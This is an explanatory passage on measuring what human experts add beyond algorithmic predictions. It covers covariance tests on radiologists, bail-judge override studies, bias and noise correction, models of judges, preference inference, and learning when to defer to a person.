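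An infinite class, such as all small decision trees, needs a learning procedure called boosting. The program starts with a rough predictor and searches for a model in the class that would noticeably reduce the error among cases that receive the same prediction. It uses that model to improve the predictor, then repeats the search until it finds no more useful improvements. The cases that share a final prediction form the groups. In the emergency-room study, this reduced more than 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics to seven groups. The physicians' judgements still added information that no decision tree with up to three levels could provide.

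The choice of class determines what a positive result means. If the class contains only small trees, a positive result may mean that the physician has private information, or that the physician combines the recorded data in a way a small tree cannot. A richer class makes it less likely that the result comes only from how the physician combines recorded data, but its groups are harder to find and need more data.

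### The regression and its guaranteed gain

Once the clinic has the groups, it fits a separate line in each one, predicting the outcome from the person's judgement:

predicted risk = γ + βŶ, where β = Cov(Y, Ŷ) / Var(Ŷ).

If the person's judgement is unrelated to the outcome in a group, the covariance is zero, so β is zero and the prediction is the group's average risk. The method therefore uses the person's judgement only in groups where it helps predict the outcome.

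For the 200 patients at 30% risk, let Ŷ be 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise. The radiologist flagged 30% of them, 30% were ill, and 45 of the 200 were both flagged and ill. The covariance is

45/200 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.225 − 0.090 = 0.135.

The variance of her flags is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so β is 0.135 / 0.21, or about 0.64, and γ is about 0.11. The regression predicts a risk of 75% for flagged patients and 10.7% for the rest, which matches the actual rates of 45 in 60 and 15 in 140. It reduces the average squared error from 0.210 to 0.123. Treating each of her answers as a certain yes or no would reduce the error only to 0.150.

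Alur and colleagues proved that this method has a guaranteed minimum gain. In every group, and for every model f in the class,

error of the regression + 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ error of f + 2α.

A regression line on Ŷ reduces the squared error of the group's average by Cov(Y, Ŷ)² / Var(Ŷ). Since Ŷ lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most ¼, so the reduction is at least four times the squared covariance. Each model's covariance with the outcome is at most α, so no model can beat the group's average by more than 2α. Together, these two bounds give the theorem.

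For the 200 patients, the minimum gain is 4 × 0.135² = 0.073 if α is zero, and 0.053 if α is 0.01. The actual gain over the model's 30% is 0.087. The minimum is lower because its formula uses the largest possible variance for her answers, which would occur if she flagged half the patients.

The theorem's guaranteed minimum gain can be far below the actual gain when a person gives cautious probabilities. For the 100 patients with identical X-rays, the radiologist said 50% or 10%, and the covariance is only 0.04. The theorem guarantees a gain of 0.006, but the regression achieves the full drop from 0.21 to 0.17, a gain of 0.04.

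The regression can also undo some anchoring. If the radiologist always moved halfway towards the model's 30%, she would answer 40% and 20% instead of 50% and 10%, and the fitted line would stretch her answers back. But if she moved by a different amount each time, the line could not fully recover her original answers, and if she moved all the way to 30% it could recover nothing. The clinic therefore still needs her first judgement. A constant bias does no harm here, since adding ten points to all her answers leaves the covariance unchanged.

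A second theorem, which applies to models that answer only yes or no, helps the clinic decide whether any model could replace her. Suppose that for each group, the class contains a model such that someone who knew its answer would learn nothing more about the outcome from her judgement. Then the covariance between her judgement and the outcome cannot exceed √(α/2) in any group. With α at 0.01, the limit is 0.071. Her covariance is 0.135, so no model in the class can fully explain what she knows.

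These results assume that the clinic knows the true covariances, but it must estimate them from a limited number of patients, and a line fitted to a small group may follow chance patterns. The clinic should fit the regression on some patients and measure the gain on others. It can also shuffle the outcomes within a group many times to see how large a covariance can arise by chance. For the 200 patients, random flags would catch 18 of the ill on average and rarely more than 24, so chance does not explain the 45 actually caught.

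### What radiologists added to eight models

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 500 chest X-rays, using eight models from the leaderboard of a public competition. The condition was atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. Three radiologists provided the human judgements, and the majority vote of five others served as the correct answer. Overall, the radiologists and the models performed about equally well.

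The researchers then divided the patients into two groups by clustering the models' predictions. In one group of 148 patients, nearly 30% of the total, all eight models classified every patient as having atelectasis. The radiologists disagreed with the models about some of these patients. One radiologist correctly identified 42.9% of the patients who did not have the condition but missed 16% of those who did. All three radiologists scored higher than all eight models in this group on the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of accuracy that is zero when every patient gets the same answer.

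Counting correct answers gives a less impressive result. The published percentages correspond to 106 patients with atelectasis and 42 without, so the models were correct for 106 of the 148. Two of the radiologists were correct for 107 and the other for 97. Handing these patients to a radiologist would therefore have reduced the number of errors by at most one. Using the same readings in a regression helps more. When the radiologist described above said yes, 79% of the patients had atelectasis, and when that radiologist said no, 49% did. Using those two rates instead of the group's 72% gives a real but modest improvement, lowering the squared error from 0.203 to 0.187 on the same patients used to calculate the rates.

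Alur and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound on what radiologists can add, because these radiologists saw only the X-ray. For the same reason, the result is not evidence that radiologists had private information. They found something in the images that eight particular models missed, and a newer model might find it too. Other radiologists also supplied the correct answers, so the test would count a habit that radiologists share as knowledge. The results were similar for two of the other four conditions examined, and the remaining two had too few cases to be sure.

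Another of their experiments is closer to a test of private information. People looked at photographs of groups who had tried an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had succeeded. The models received only 33 features taken from each photograph and its setting, such as the number of people and their ages. The best-performing set of participants was right 67.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for a predictor built from small boosted decision trees. Yet within every subset of photographs that the trees could not divide further, the human guesses still helped to predict who had succeeded, which a comparison of average accuracy would not have shown.

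### Knowledge that would not change the decision

A better prediction is useful to the clinic only if it leads to a better decision. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, therefore measure what a person adds in payoffs. They fit one program to predict the outcome from the model's answer alone and another to predict it from both the model's and the person's answers. They work out the best action under each prediction and compare the average payoffs. The difference is the most a real team could gain by adding the person's judgement.

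In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) apply this objection to the test of Alur and colleagues. They define boundary regret as the loss from keeping the model's action after the person's judgement has changed the probabilities. Its average over the judgements the person might give equals the value of asking her. If none of those judgements would change the action, asking her has no value, however much she improves the prediction.

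The example of the 200 patients shows how much this depends on costs. In every row below, the clinic knows the same two rates, 75% for flagged patients and 10.7% for the rest, but the costs of treatment and missed illness vary.

| Cost of treating a healthy patient | Cost of missing an ill one | Treat if risk exceeds | Total cost without her flags | Total cost with her flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
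| 1 | 1 | 50% | 60 (treat nobody) | 30 (treat the flagged) |
| 1 | 5 | 17% | 140 (treat everybody) | 90 (treat the flagged) |
| 5 | 1 | 83% | 60 (treat nobody) | 60 (treat nobody) |

In the last row, even a flagged patient's 75% risk is too low to justify treatment, so the radiologist's knowledge saves nothing.

Shah and colleagues tested the same three weightings of missed illnesses against false alarms on 500 chest X-rays, with five radiologists each judging five conditions, for 25 reader-task pairs. On average, the radiologists' answers improved the model's predictions substantially. When both kinds of error counted equally, cases where a radiologist's answer improved the prediction more also tended to have more decision value, with an average correlation of 0.48 across the 25 pairs. When a missed illness counted five times as much as a false alarm, the relationship disappeared. When a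 false alarm counted five times as much, only 7 of the 25 pairs had any decision value. Even among the tenth of cases where reader and model disagreed most, 97.4% had none. These values are estimates that depend on well-calibrated probabilities, and here too the correct answers came from other radiologists.

The covariance test is still useful because it shows whether the radiologist has any knowledge the model lacks, and without such knowledge there can be no decision value. But a new drug or a bed shortage can change the consequences of a decision, and the clinic then needs to recalculate that value even though the radiologist's knowledge hasn't changed.

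### Outcomes that nobody observes

All these tests need outcomes, but human decisions often determine which outcomes anyone sees. This is the selective labels problem. A court learns whether a defendant commits a crime while awaiting trial only if a judge releases him. The clinic's log has similar gaps wherever nobody ordered a test.

Suppose the clinic tests all 60 patients the radiologist flags and none of the other 140. If the clinic uses only the tested patients, everyone in the data has a flag, so it can't calculate whether flags predict illness. If it assumes the untested patients were healthy, it counts the 15 ill patients she missed as healthy, which raises her covariance from 0.135 to 0.158 and makes her judgment look better than it is.

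The clinic can estimate the missing outcomes by testing a random sample of the patients she does not flag. A court can't easily release defendants at random, so researchers have to estimate their outcomes another way.

### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) tested whether bail judges in a large American city knew something an algorithm did not. Their 2023 working paper describes 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention.

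A judge may override an algorithm because she ranks defendants differently or because she prefers to release more people. To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they compared her decisions with releasing the 85% to whom the algorithm gave the lowest risk scores. They measured accuracy by how many of the released defendants missed a court date or were arrested again.

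Judges detained some defendants whom the algorithm would have released, so nobody knows what those defendants would have done. The court's rota assigned cases to judges almost at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants at a given time. If a judge had released everyone, her misconduct rate would have been the rate for the whole mix. No judge did, but some came close, so the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate, fitted a line and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for defendants below each of a series of risk-score cutoffs to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at different levels of leniency. Finally, they adjusted for chance variation in the judges' results.

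An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' decisions increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, though this figure has a standard error of 14 points. The judges were detaining many of the wrong people, since 15.9% of the defendants they released committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the court had released everyone.

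The results depend somewhat on extending the line correctly. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and, for the remaining defendants, made the assumption most favourable to the judges, at least 87% of the judges still did worse. Without the random assignment, the researchers could have learned almost nothing from the data, because assuming the best and worst about every detained defendant gives a range from 0% to 98%.

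### Why most overrides failed and some succeeded

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Their success does not seem to be luck, because judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise. But the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the 10% exactly. To study what set the better judges apart, the researchers used a looser "high-skill" group of everyone with less than a 90% probability of being worse than the algorithm. That group probably includes some judges who were slightly worse than the algorithm.

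High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar in the data the algorithm used. The researchers then trained a program for each group to imitate its release decisions from those data alone. The two programs performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the original algorithm. The high-skill judges did better than the program imitating them, while the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. In older research on clinical prediction, a model of a person's habits of judgment usually beat the person. That was true of most judges here, but the high-skill judges made better decisions by departing from their habits.

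The high-skill judges must have used information outside the algorithm's inputs. Judges also had a report with details such as the defendant's address, the full charges and a pretrial officer's concerns. Low-skill judges gave too much weight to a missing telephone number or an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to the officer's concerns, which predicted more. After hearing a case in which someone on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, low-skill judges' release rate for the unrelated defendants who came next fell by 5.6 percentage points. High-skill judges showed no such change. In a survey of 28 judges, the high-skill ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on race.

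Experience made no measurable difference to whether a judge was in the high-skill group, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in it. Poor feedback makes reliable intuition hard to learn, and may be part of the reason so many experienced judges did badly. When a released defendant is arrested again, the case usually goes to a different judge, so the one who released him may not learn about the mistake. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

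Much of the judges' extra information was written in the report, so a designer could give some of it to the algorithm. But those details explained only a small part of the difference between the two groups when the researchers added them to the imitations, and most of what the better judges knew remains unidentified.

High-skill judges more often attached conditions such as drug treatment or supervision to a defendant's release, which may explain some of their advantage over the algorithm. If those conditions prevented misconduct, the judges would have had better results even without predicting any better. This would still be a good reason to keep them involved, but a program that learned only whom they released would not reproduce their success.

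The average result for all 62 judges would support removing their power to override, but the results for the best few would support keeping it. A system that can measure its users individually can set different rules for different people, although estimates this imprecise are a weak basis for ranking particular judges.

### Rare exceptions and goals outside the measured outcome

A covariance test can easily miss someone who knows about rare exceptions. Suppose the radiologist agrees with the model about 199 of the 200 patients and flags only one, who is indeed ill. Her covariance is only 0.0035, and a random flag would have been right 30% of the time because 30% of the group is ill. She may have noticed a rare, decisive fact, like Professor Glotz's broken leg, but the clinic can't tell from one case. It would have to collect such flags over a much longer period and check how often they were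 right. A low covariance may therefore mean that she knows nothing the model doesn't, or that what she knows rarely matters.

The test also counts knowledge only if it helps predict the outcome the clinic chose to measure. Suppose some of the 15 patients she flagged who did not have pneumonia had a suspicious nodule, or lived alone and could not have returned if they got worse. Flagging them may have been right, but a test scored on pneumonia counts those flags as mistakes. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a single, well-defined measure of error and a stable population, and that it leaves out aims such as fairness.

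Bail is an unusually favourable case for this test because the law told these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues still checked whether the apparently poor judges were pursuing another goal. Their results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller racial disparities, so concern for racial fairness does not explain the others' errors. At least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every subgroup the researchers examined by race, age, education and severity of charge. But a judge who knowingly accepted more risk so that a defendant could keep his job or look after his children would still look unskilled in this analysis.

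People in most professions have several legitimate goals, which they may not mention unless asked. The note in the clinic's log can record whether a flag was about pneumonia or something else, such as a nodule or the patient's ability to return. The clinic can then check the pneumonia flags against the pneumonia tests and follow up the nodules separately. No test of predictive accuracy can settle whether the circumstances of the patient who lives alone should affect the decision at all, so the clinic has to decide that itself.

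## Finding and correcting cognitive biases

A radiologist can have information the model lacks and still misjudge how much it matters. She may be right that a patient is breathing hard, then raise her probability estimate by 40 points when 20 would be correct. If the clinic can measure errors like this, it can remove them and keep her information.

### Noise audits

The easiest check is a noise audit, which doesn't require knowing how the cases turned out. Several people judge the same cases independently, or one person judges the same cases twice. The book *Noise* describes a study in which 208 criminal judges recommended sentences for 16 invented cases. All of them chose prison in only three cases. In one case, the average recommendation was 1.1 years and the longest was 15 years.

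To audit one radiologist, the clinic can put old X-rays back in her queue after a few months without telling her which they are. A steady bias is the same both times, so it cancels when the clinic subtracts one reading from the other. Only the noise remains, and since both readings contain it,

average squared difference = 2 × noise².

The radiologist's errors had a variance of 225, of which 144 came from reading the image and 81 from judging the patient's appearance. If her image-reading errors are independent each time, the average squared difference between two readings of the same image will be 288, and half of that is 144. The audit can't measure the other 81, because she can't see the patients again. It also can't show that she reads 10 points too high, because that error is the same in both readings and cancels out when they are subtracted.

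### Features that predict a person's errors

To find a bias, the clinic subtracts the outcome of each case (100 if the patient was ill, 0 if not) from the radiologist's stated percent probability to get her error. If she made the best use of what she knew at the time, none of it would predict her errors. The clinic can therefore regress the errors on recorded features such as the patient's age and address or the result of the previous case. A coefficient clearly different from zero means that she gives that feature the wrong weight.

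Suppose half the patients smoke, and her probabilities are 18 points too high for smokers and 2 points too high for everyone else. Her average bias is still 10 points. Subtracting 10 from every judgement would lower her mean squared error from 325 to 225, but her probabilities would still be 8 points too high for smokers and 8 too low for the rest. These remaining errors contribute 64 of the 225. The error equation counts the 64 as noise because it is scatter around her average error, and it could account for most of the 81 that the audit missed. Subtracting 18 points for smokers and 2 for the others would remove the 64 as well, lowering her error to 161.

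Such patterns take many cases to establish. When the risk is about 30%, the estimated difference between 100 smokers and 100 non-smokers has a standard error of about 7 points, which is just small enough to detect a difference of 16 points. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 1,500 patients, more than the clinic has. If the clinic tries many features, some will appear to matter by chance, so it should also confirm any pattern on later cases.

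The regression can find only biases linked to recorded features. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) describes an algorithm that was given only the pixels of defendants' mug shots and accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in whom judges jailed. Few designers would have thought to include the face as a feature. Ludwig and Mullainathan then had people interact with the algorithm to work out what about the faces mattered.

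A feature that predicts decisions does not necessarily predict errors. If judges release white defendants more often than Black ones, part of the gap could reflect differences in risk that the data omit. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) accounts for such differences by using the near-random assignment of judges in New York City to estimate the average risk of misconduct for each race. It attributes about two-thirds of the gap in release rates to discrimination, which it defines to include both racial bias and the use of race as a guide to risk.

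### Decisions compared with predicted risk

Many organisations record what people decided but not how likely they thought each outcome was. Researchers can then compare the decisions with a model's predictions of risk. In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer compared physicians' testing decisions with a program's predictions of which patients were having a heart attack. Physicians tested some patients at predictably low risk, who did not benefit, and did not test others at predictably high risk, some of whom later suffered serious harm or died. Fear of lawsuits or payment for each test could explain overtesting, but incentives less easily explain overtesting and undertesting together, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer attributed the pattern to errors of judgement. The physicians seemed to use too simple a picture of risk and to give too much weight to striking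 symptoms such as chest pain.

A decision that departs from predicted risk is not always a mistake. A judge who detains a defendant with a low risk score may have misjudged him, or she may know something about him or have aims that the score leaves out. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, proved that without further assumptions, no pattern of decisions can establish that she made a mistake, because some combination of preferences and private information will always fit it.

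Two assumptions make Rambachan's test possible. The first restricts which characteristics can affect the judge's preferences. For example, it may allow that she prefers to treat defendants of different races differently, but assume that missed court dates matter to her only as a sign of risk. The second limits how detained defendants could have behaved if released. Researchers can work out these limits by comparing judges who see similar defendants.

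In an invented example of the test, a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants with clean records, and 8 of those released miss a court date. Even if the 10 she detains would all have missed theirs, the total would be only 18 in 100. A strict judge releases 60 of every 100 similar defendants, and 6 of those released miss a date. That leaves at most 12 of the 40 she detains, or 30%, who would have missed one. But she also releases some defendants of the same race with long records, and 40% of them miss a date.

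If her beliefs were accurate, she would release people below some level of risk and detain people above it, so the people she released could never be riskier on average than the people she detained. In this case, the average risk is 40% among those she releases and at most 30% among those she detains. Nothing she saw in the courtroom could explain this reversal.

At least 20% of New York City judges failed this test between 2008 and 2013, according to a technical report by Rambachan and Jens Ludwig, updated in 2024 as *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*. These judges underreacted to differences in risk, treating the most and least dangerous defendants too much alike. The true share of judges who make mistakes could be higher, because a judge can make many mistakes and still pass the test. Angelova and colleagues' much higher figure of 90% counts every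 judge who did worse than an algorithm, even if unusual aims could explain the difference. A judge might also fail Rambachan's test because of aims that the first assumption rules out.

### Replacing a person with a model of that person

If a person's judgements are inconsistent, a designer can fit a simple formula to them and use the formula instead. Goldberg (1970) set out the method in *Man versus Model of Man*. The person judges a set of cases described by numerical cues, and a linear regression models the judge by finding the cue weights that best predict those judgements. The regression doesn't use outcomes, so the method works even where nobody has recorded them.

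Goldberg tested models of 29 clinical psychologists who had judged whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic from 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. For 86% of the psychologists, the model's judgements correlated more closely with the patients' actual diagnoses than the psychologist's did. The average gain in correlation was small, from 0.28 to 0.31. When Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the cases and compared it with the psychologist on the rest, the model still did better in 72% of comparisons.

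The gain depends on two opposing effects:

model's validity − judge's validity = G·Rₑ(1 − Rₛ) − C√(1 − Rₑ²)√(1 − Rₛ²).

Validity is the correlation with the true outcome. Rₑ measures how well the best linear formula predicts the outcome, Rₛ how well the model of the judge predicts the judgements, and G how closely the formula's and the model's predictions agree. C is the correlation between what the formula leaves unexplained in the outcome and what the model leaves unexplained in the judgements. The first term is the gain from consistency, and the second is the loss of anything valid in the judgements that the model can't capture. With Goldberg's averages, the gain was about 0.07 and the loss about 0.05.

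The psychologists had only the 11 scores, so C could reflect only their use of patterns that a linear formula misses. When a person has private information, C reflects that too. A model of the radiologist built from image data would therefore miss how she distinguishes patients who look ill from patients who look well.

The model also keeps any consistent bias. If the radiologist's readings are 10 points too high, the estimates from a formula fitted to them will be too. Averaging the 29 psychologists' judgments gave a correlation of 0.35, which was higher than modelling a typical psychologist achieved. Modelling that average did not improve the correlation further, because averaging had already removed most of the noise.

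In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) collected five such comparisons and added a harder test. If a model of a judge works because it captures the judge's expertise, its weights should predict better than random weights. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan therefore built thousands of formulas with random weights, fixing only the direction of each cue so that, for example, higher test scores always counted in a student's favour.

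| Correlation with the true outcome | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
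| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

The models of the judges predicted more accurately than the judges every time, but models with random weights did about as well, and models with equal weights did better. The judges' useful knowledge seems to have been which cues to look at and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes describes a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the coded features did. A clinic might likewise learn more from the radiologist's note that a patient is breathing hard than from the radiologist's final percentage.

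The method does not always work at the first attempt, because a badly chosen formula can make people look more insightful than they are. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers averaged about 74% accuracy, against 72% for models of their judgments. When Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling some very skewed financial ratios, 72% of the models beat the officers they were based on.

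Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) made a similar comparison with bail judges in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They trained an algorithm to predict whom judges would release, instead of which defendants would misbehave, and then used its predictions to decide who should go free. These decisions were better than the judges' own. In the version published in 2018, Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that inconsistency harmed the judges' decisions more than private information improved them. The inconsistency might have come from mood, or from a striking detail such as a defendant's appearance.

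That result is an average, though. In the study by Angelova and colleagues, high-skill judges did better than the program that imitated them, so replacing every judge with a model would have discarded what the best ones knew. A model of a judge is most useful when the judge has little private information and nobody has recorded outcomes. If the clinic has recorded outcomes, it can usually do better by fitting a formula to them.

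Removing noise can also make bias harder to find. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) shows in a theoretical model that an algorithm trained on past human decisions can correct their bias only if the decisions were noisy enough. If a manager never hires a certain kind of applicant, the records don't show how such applicants perform, but if the manager is inconsistent and sometimes hires one, an algorithm can learn from the result. This is another reason for the clinic to test some patients at random.

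### Recalibrating stated probabilities

Once the clinic has found a bias, the simplest correction is to replace the radiologist's number with the rate at which patients given that number turn out to be ill. If 30 of every 100 patients she puts at 40% have pneumonia, the clinic can read her 40% as 30%. She will give few numbers as many as 100 times, so in practice the clinic fits a line or curve to all her past judgements.

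A fitted line corrects for noise as well as bias. Suppose the correct probabilities average 30% with a standard deviation of 30 points, while hers average 40% and contain noise with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the noise is unrelated to the true risk, the best line has a slope of

900 / (900 + 225) = 0.8,

and the correction is

corrected probability = 30 + 0.8 × (stated probability − 40).

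Her 80% becomes 62% and her 10% becomes 6%. The line pulls extreme answers toward the average because an unusually high answer is partly high by chance. It reduces her mean squared error from 325 to 180, whereas subtracting 10 points from every answer would reduce it only to 225.

Recalibration adjusts all of a clinician's 40% estimates in the same way, so it can't correct an error that affects only some of those patients. If she overestimates probabilities for smokers, the recalibration formula has to include smoking.

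### Treating an opinion as evidence

Some judgements come as a yes or no, and the clinic can treat these as it would treat a laboratory test. Among the 200 patients to whom the model gave 30%, the radiologist flagged 45 of the 60 who were ill, or 75%, and 15 of the 140 who were well, or 10.7%. A flag is therefore seven times as common among the ill as among the well. This number is the likelihood ratio, and it measures the strength of her opinion as evidence. By Bayes' rule,

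odds after her flag = odds before × 7,

where the odds are the probability of illness divided by the probability of no illness. A risk of 30% means odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying by 7 gives 3 to 1, or 75%, which matches the actual rate among the patients she flagged. For a patient at 5% the odds are 1 to 19, which become 7 to 19, or 27%.

Her silence is evidence too. She left 25% of the ill and 89.3% of the well unflagged, a ratio of 0.28.

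| Model's risk | Risk if she flags the patient | Risk if she does not |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 75% | 10.7% |
| 60% | 91% | 30% |

The same flag from the same radiologist can thus mean a patient is probably ill or probably well. A clinic that knew only that her flags are right 75% of the time would badly overestimate the chance of illness in patients whose prior risk is 5%.

The calculation assumes that she catches the same share of ill patients, and wrongly flags the same share of well ones, at every level of risk. This may be wrong, because ill patients to whom the model gives a 5% risk probably have X-rays that show fewer signs of illness, so she may miss more of them too. If her flag rests partly on the X-ray, multiplying the model's odds by 7 would then count the X-ray twice. The clinic should measure the ratio separately at each level of risk where it can. But 200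 patients at 5% risk include only about ten who are ill, so the estimated share she catches has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

### Correcting a judgement or discarding it

A judgement is worth correcting if it still helps to predict the outcome after the clinic adjusts for its bias. Judgements with a constant bias meet this condition. But if a radiologist flags 30% of ill patients and 30% of well patients, her flags have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they contain no information about who is ill and correcting them can't help. If she flagged a smaller share of ill patients than of well patients, the clinic could in theory do the opposite of what she advised, but it should first suspect chance, a coding mistake or gaps in who was tested.

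How a judgement can be corrected also depends on its form. If someone underreacts to risk, a clinic can make their probability estimates more extreme, but a bail judge's decision to release or detain is already final, so correcting it means replacing it. It can be better to replace only the decisions where a person's judgement fails than to replace them all. Rambachan estimated the effect of replacing the New York judges who failed his test with an algorithm. Replacing only their decisions about defendants at the extremes of predicted risk, where the mistakes occurred, did at least as well as leaving the judges alone. It did up to 20% better on a measure that weighs missed court dates against detention and makes the worst assumption about missing data. Replacing all their decisions did up to 25% worse under some weightings.

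The clinic can test the correction by fitting it to older cases and trying it on newer ones. If the corrected judgement does not improve on the model alone, the clinic should leave it out but keep recording it in case that changes.

A correction can cause error when the bias shifts. Suppose the radiologist learns that she reads too high and stops doing so. If the clinic keeps subtracting 10 points, the corrected numbers will be 10 points too low, with the same squared bias of 100 as before the correction. If she overcompensates and reads 5 points too low, the corrected numbers will be 15 points too low, and the squared bias will rise to 225. Her bias can also shift when she sees the model's answers, works under a new gate or has an ordinary change of mood.

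The share of patients with pneumonia also changes. In a table made in winter, when 30% of a group has pneumonia, her flag would correspond to a 75% chance of the disease. If only 5% of similar patients have it in summer and she reads as well as before, the chance is 27%. The table would then be badly wrong, but the likelihood ratio of 7 would still hold. The clinic should always store her original judgements alongside any corrected ones, and regularly recalculate her recent average error. With 100 recent outcomes, the standard error is about 5 points, so it may take months to notice a shift of 10.

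### Telling a bias from an unusual goal

All these corrections assume that the clinic knows what the radiologist was trying to do. Suppose she recommends treating a smoker whose true risk is 20%. If she thinks a missed illness and an unnecessary treatment are equally bad, she should treat only above 50%, so she must have overestimated the risk. But if she thinks a missed illness is five times as bad, she should treat above 17%, so the same recommendation is not a mistake.

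Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this problem. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents the person's goals, and a planner p, which turns goals into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R). For any goal, some planner produces the observed behaviour. For instance, one planner produces it regardless of the goal. More observation does not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

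Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not enough to separate their goals from their biases. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the goal and planner together. By that measure, three absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit. The person might have no goals and just act this way, might be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do, or might have the opposite goals and always choose the worst way to achieve them. Each needs a program only slightly longer than one that describes the behaviour itself. A realistic account must also specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, and why it seems to affect chocolate more than wine. If a realistic account does fit, an account that reverses both the goals and the planner also fits and is almost the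 same length.

The argument that realistic accounts are more complex is informal, and simplicity depends partly on the programming language. But the concern holds if even one absurd explanation is about as simple as the right one. An observer could then pick the wrong goal and do serious damage while trying to help.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Some earlier methods assumed that people choose better options more often but make random mistakes. This fails when the mistakes are systematic, because a repeated error looks like a preference. Owain Evans and colleagues instead included specific biases in the model, such as overvaluing the near future, and inferred them together with the person's preferences. Another approach starts by assuming random mistakes,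 then has a program learn a planner that fits the behaviour better. Rambachan's test relies on a similar assumption, that a record of missed court dates affects a judge's estimate of risk but not her aims.

Others have tried to use evidence beyond behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and think her cards will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think from his confidence that he has the better hand. If an observer could read her algorithm, it would show whether she was judging from the cards or from Bob's manner. But the observer would need to know what the parts of the algorithm mean, which is hard to work out for a human brain. Asking her is easier, but people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

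The clinic has an easier problem than an observer who must work out everything a person wants, because it can choose the goal itself. It can decide how much worse a missed illness is than an unnecessary treatment, ask the radiologist only for a probability, and check her answers against outcomes. This still assumes she reports what she believes. If she says 50% for a smoker whose probability of illness she thinks is 20%, because she wants him treated, the clinic will record a bias of 30 points and begin to subtract it. Once she notices, she may start saying 80% so that the corrected figure stays at 50%.

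## Learning a gate that chooses between person and model

Once the clinic has honest readings and outcomes to check them against, it can train a gate to choose between the radiologist's answer and the model's on each new X-ray. Having the radiologist read every image would waste much of her time, so the gate has to choose before she reads it, using only the data the model receives. Researchers call this problem learning to defer. *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues) surveys 63 papers on it. In these papers, the gate is also called a rejection, deferral or abstention policy.

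### The ideal rule

Suppose the clinic's log shows that its 1,000 X-rays fall into three groups.

| Group | Cases | Model right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 700 | 95% (665) | 90% (630) |
| Unusual | 200 | 70% (140) | 85% (170) |
| Ambiguous | 100 | 60% (60) | 55% (55) |
| All | 1,000 | 86.5% (865) | 85.5% (855) |

The unusual cases are the 200 patients at 30% risk from the covariance test.

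Take one case with recorded data x. If the gate keeps it, the chance of a mistake is 1 minus the model's chance of being right. If the gate defers it, the chance of a mistake is 1 minus the person's. As long as the choice on one case does not affect the others, the system makes the fewest mistakes by taking the smaller number every time. The ideal rule is therefore to

defer when P(person right | x) > P(model right | x).

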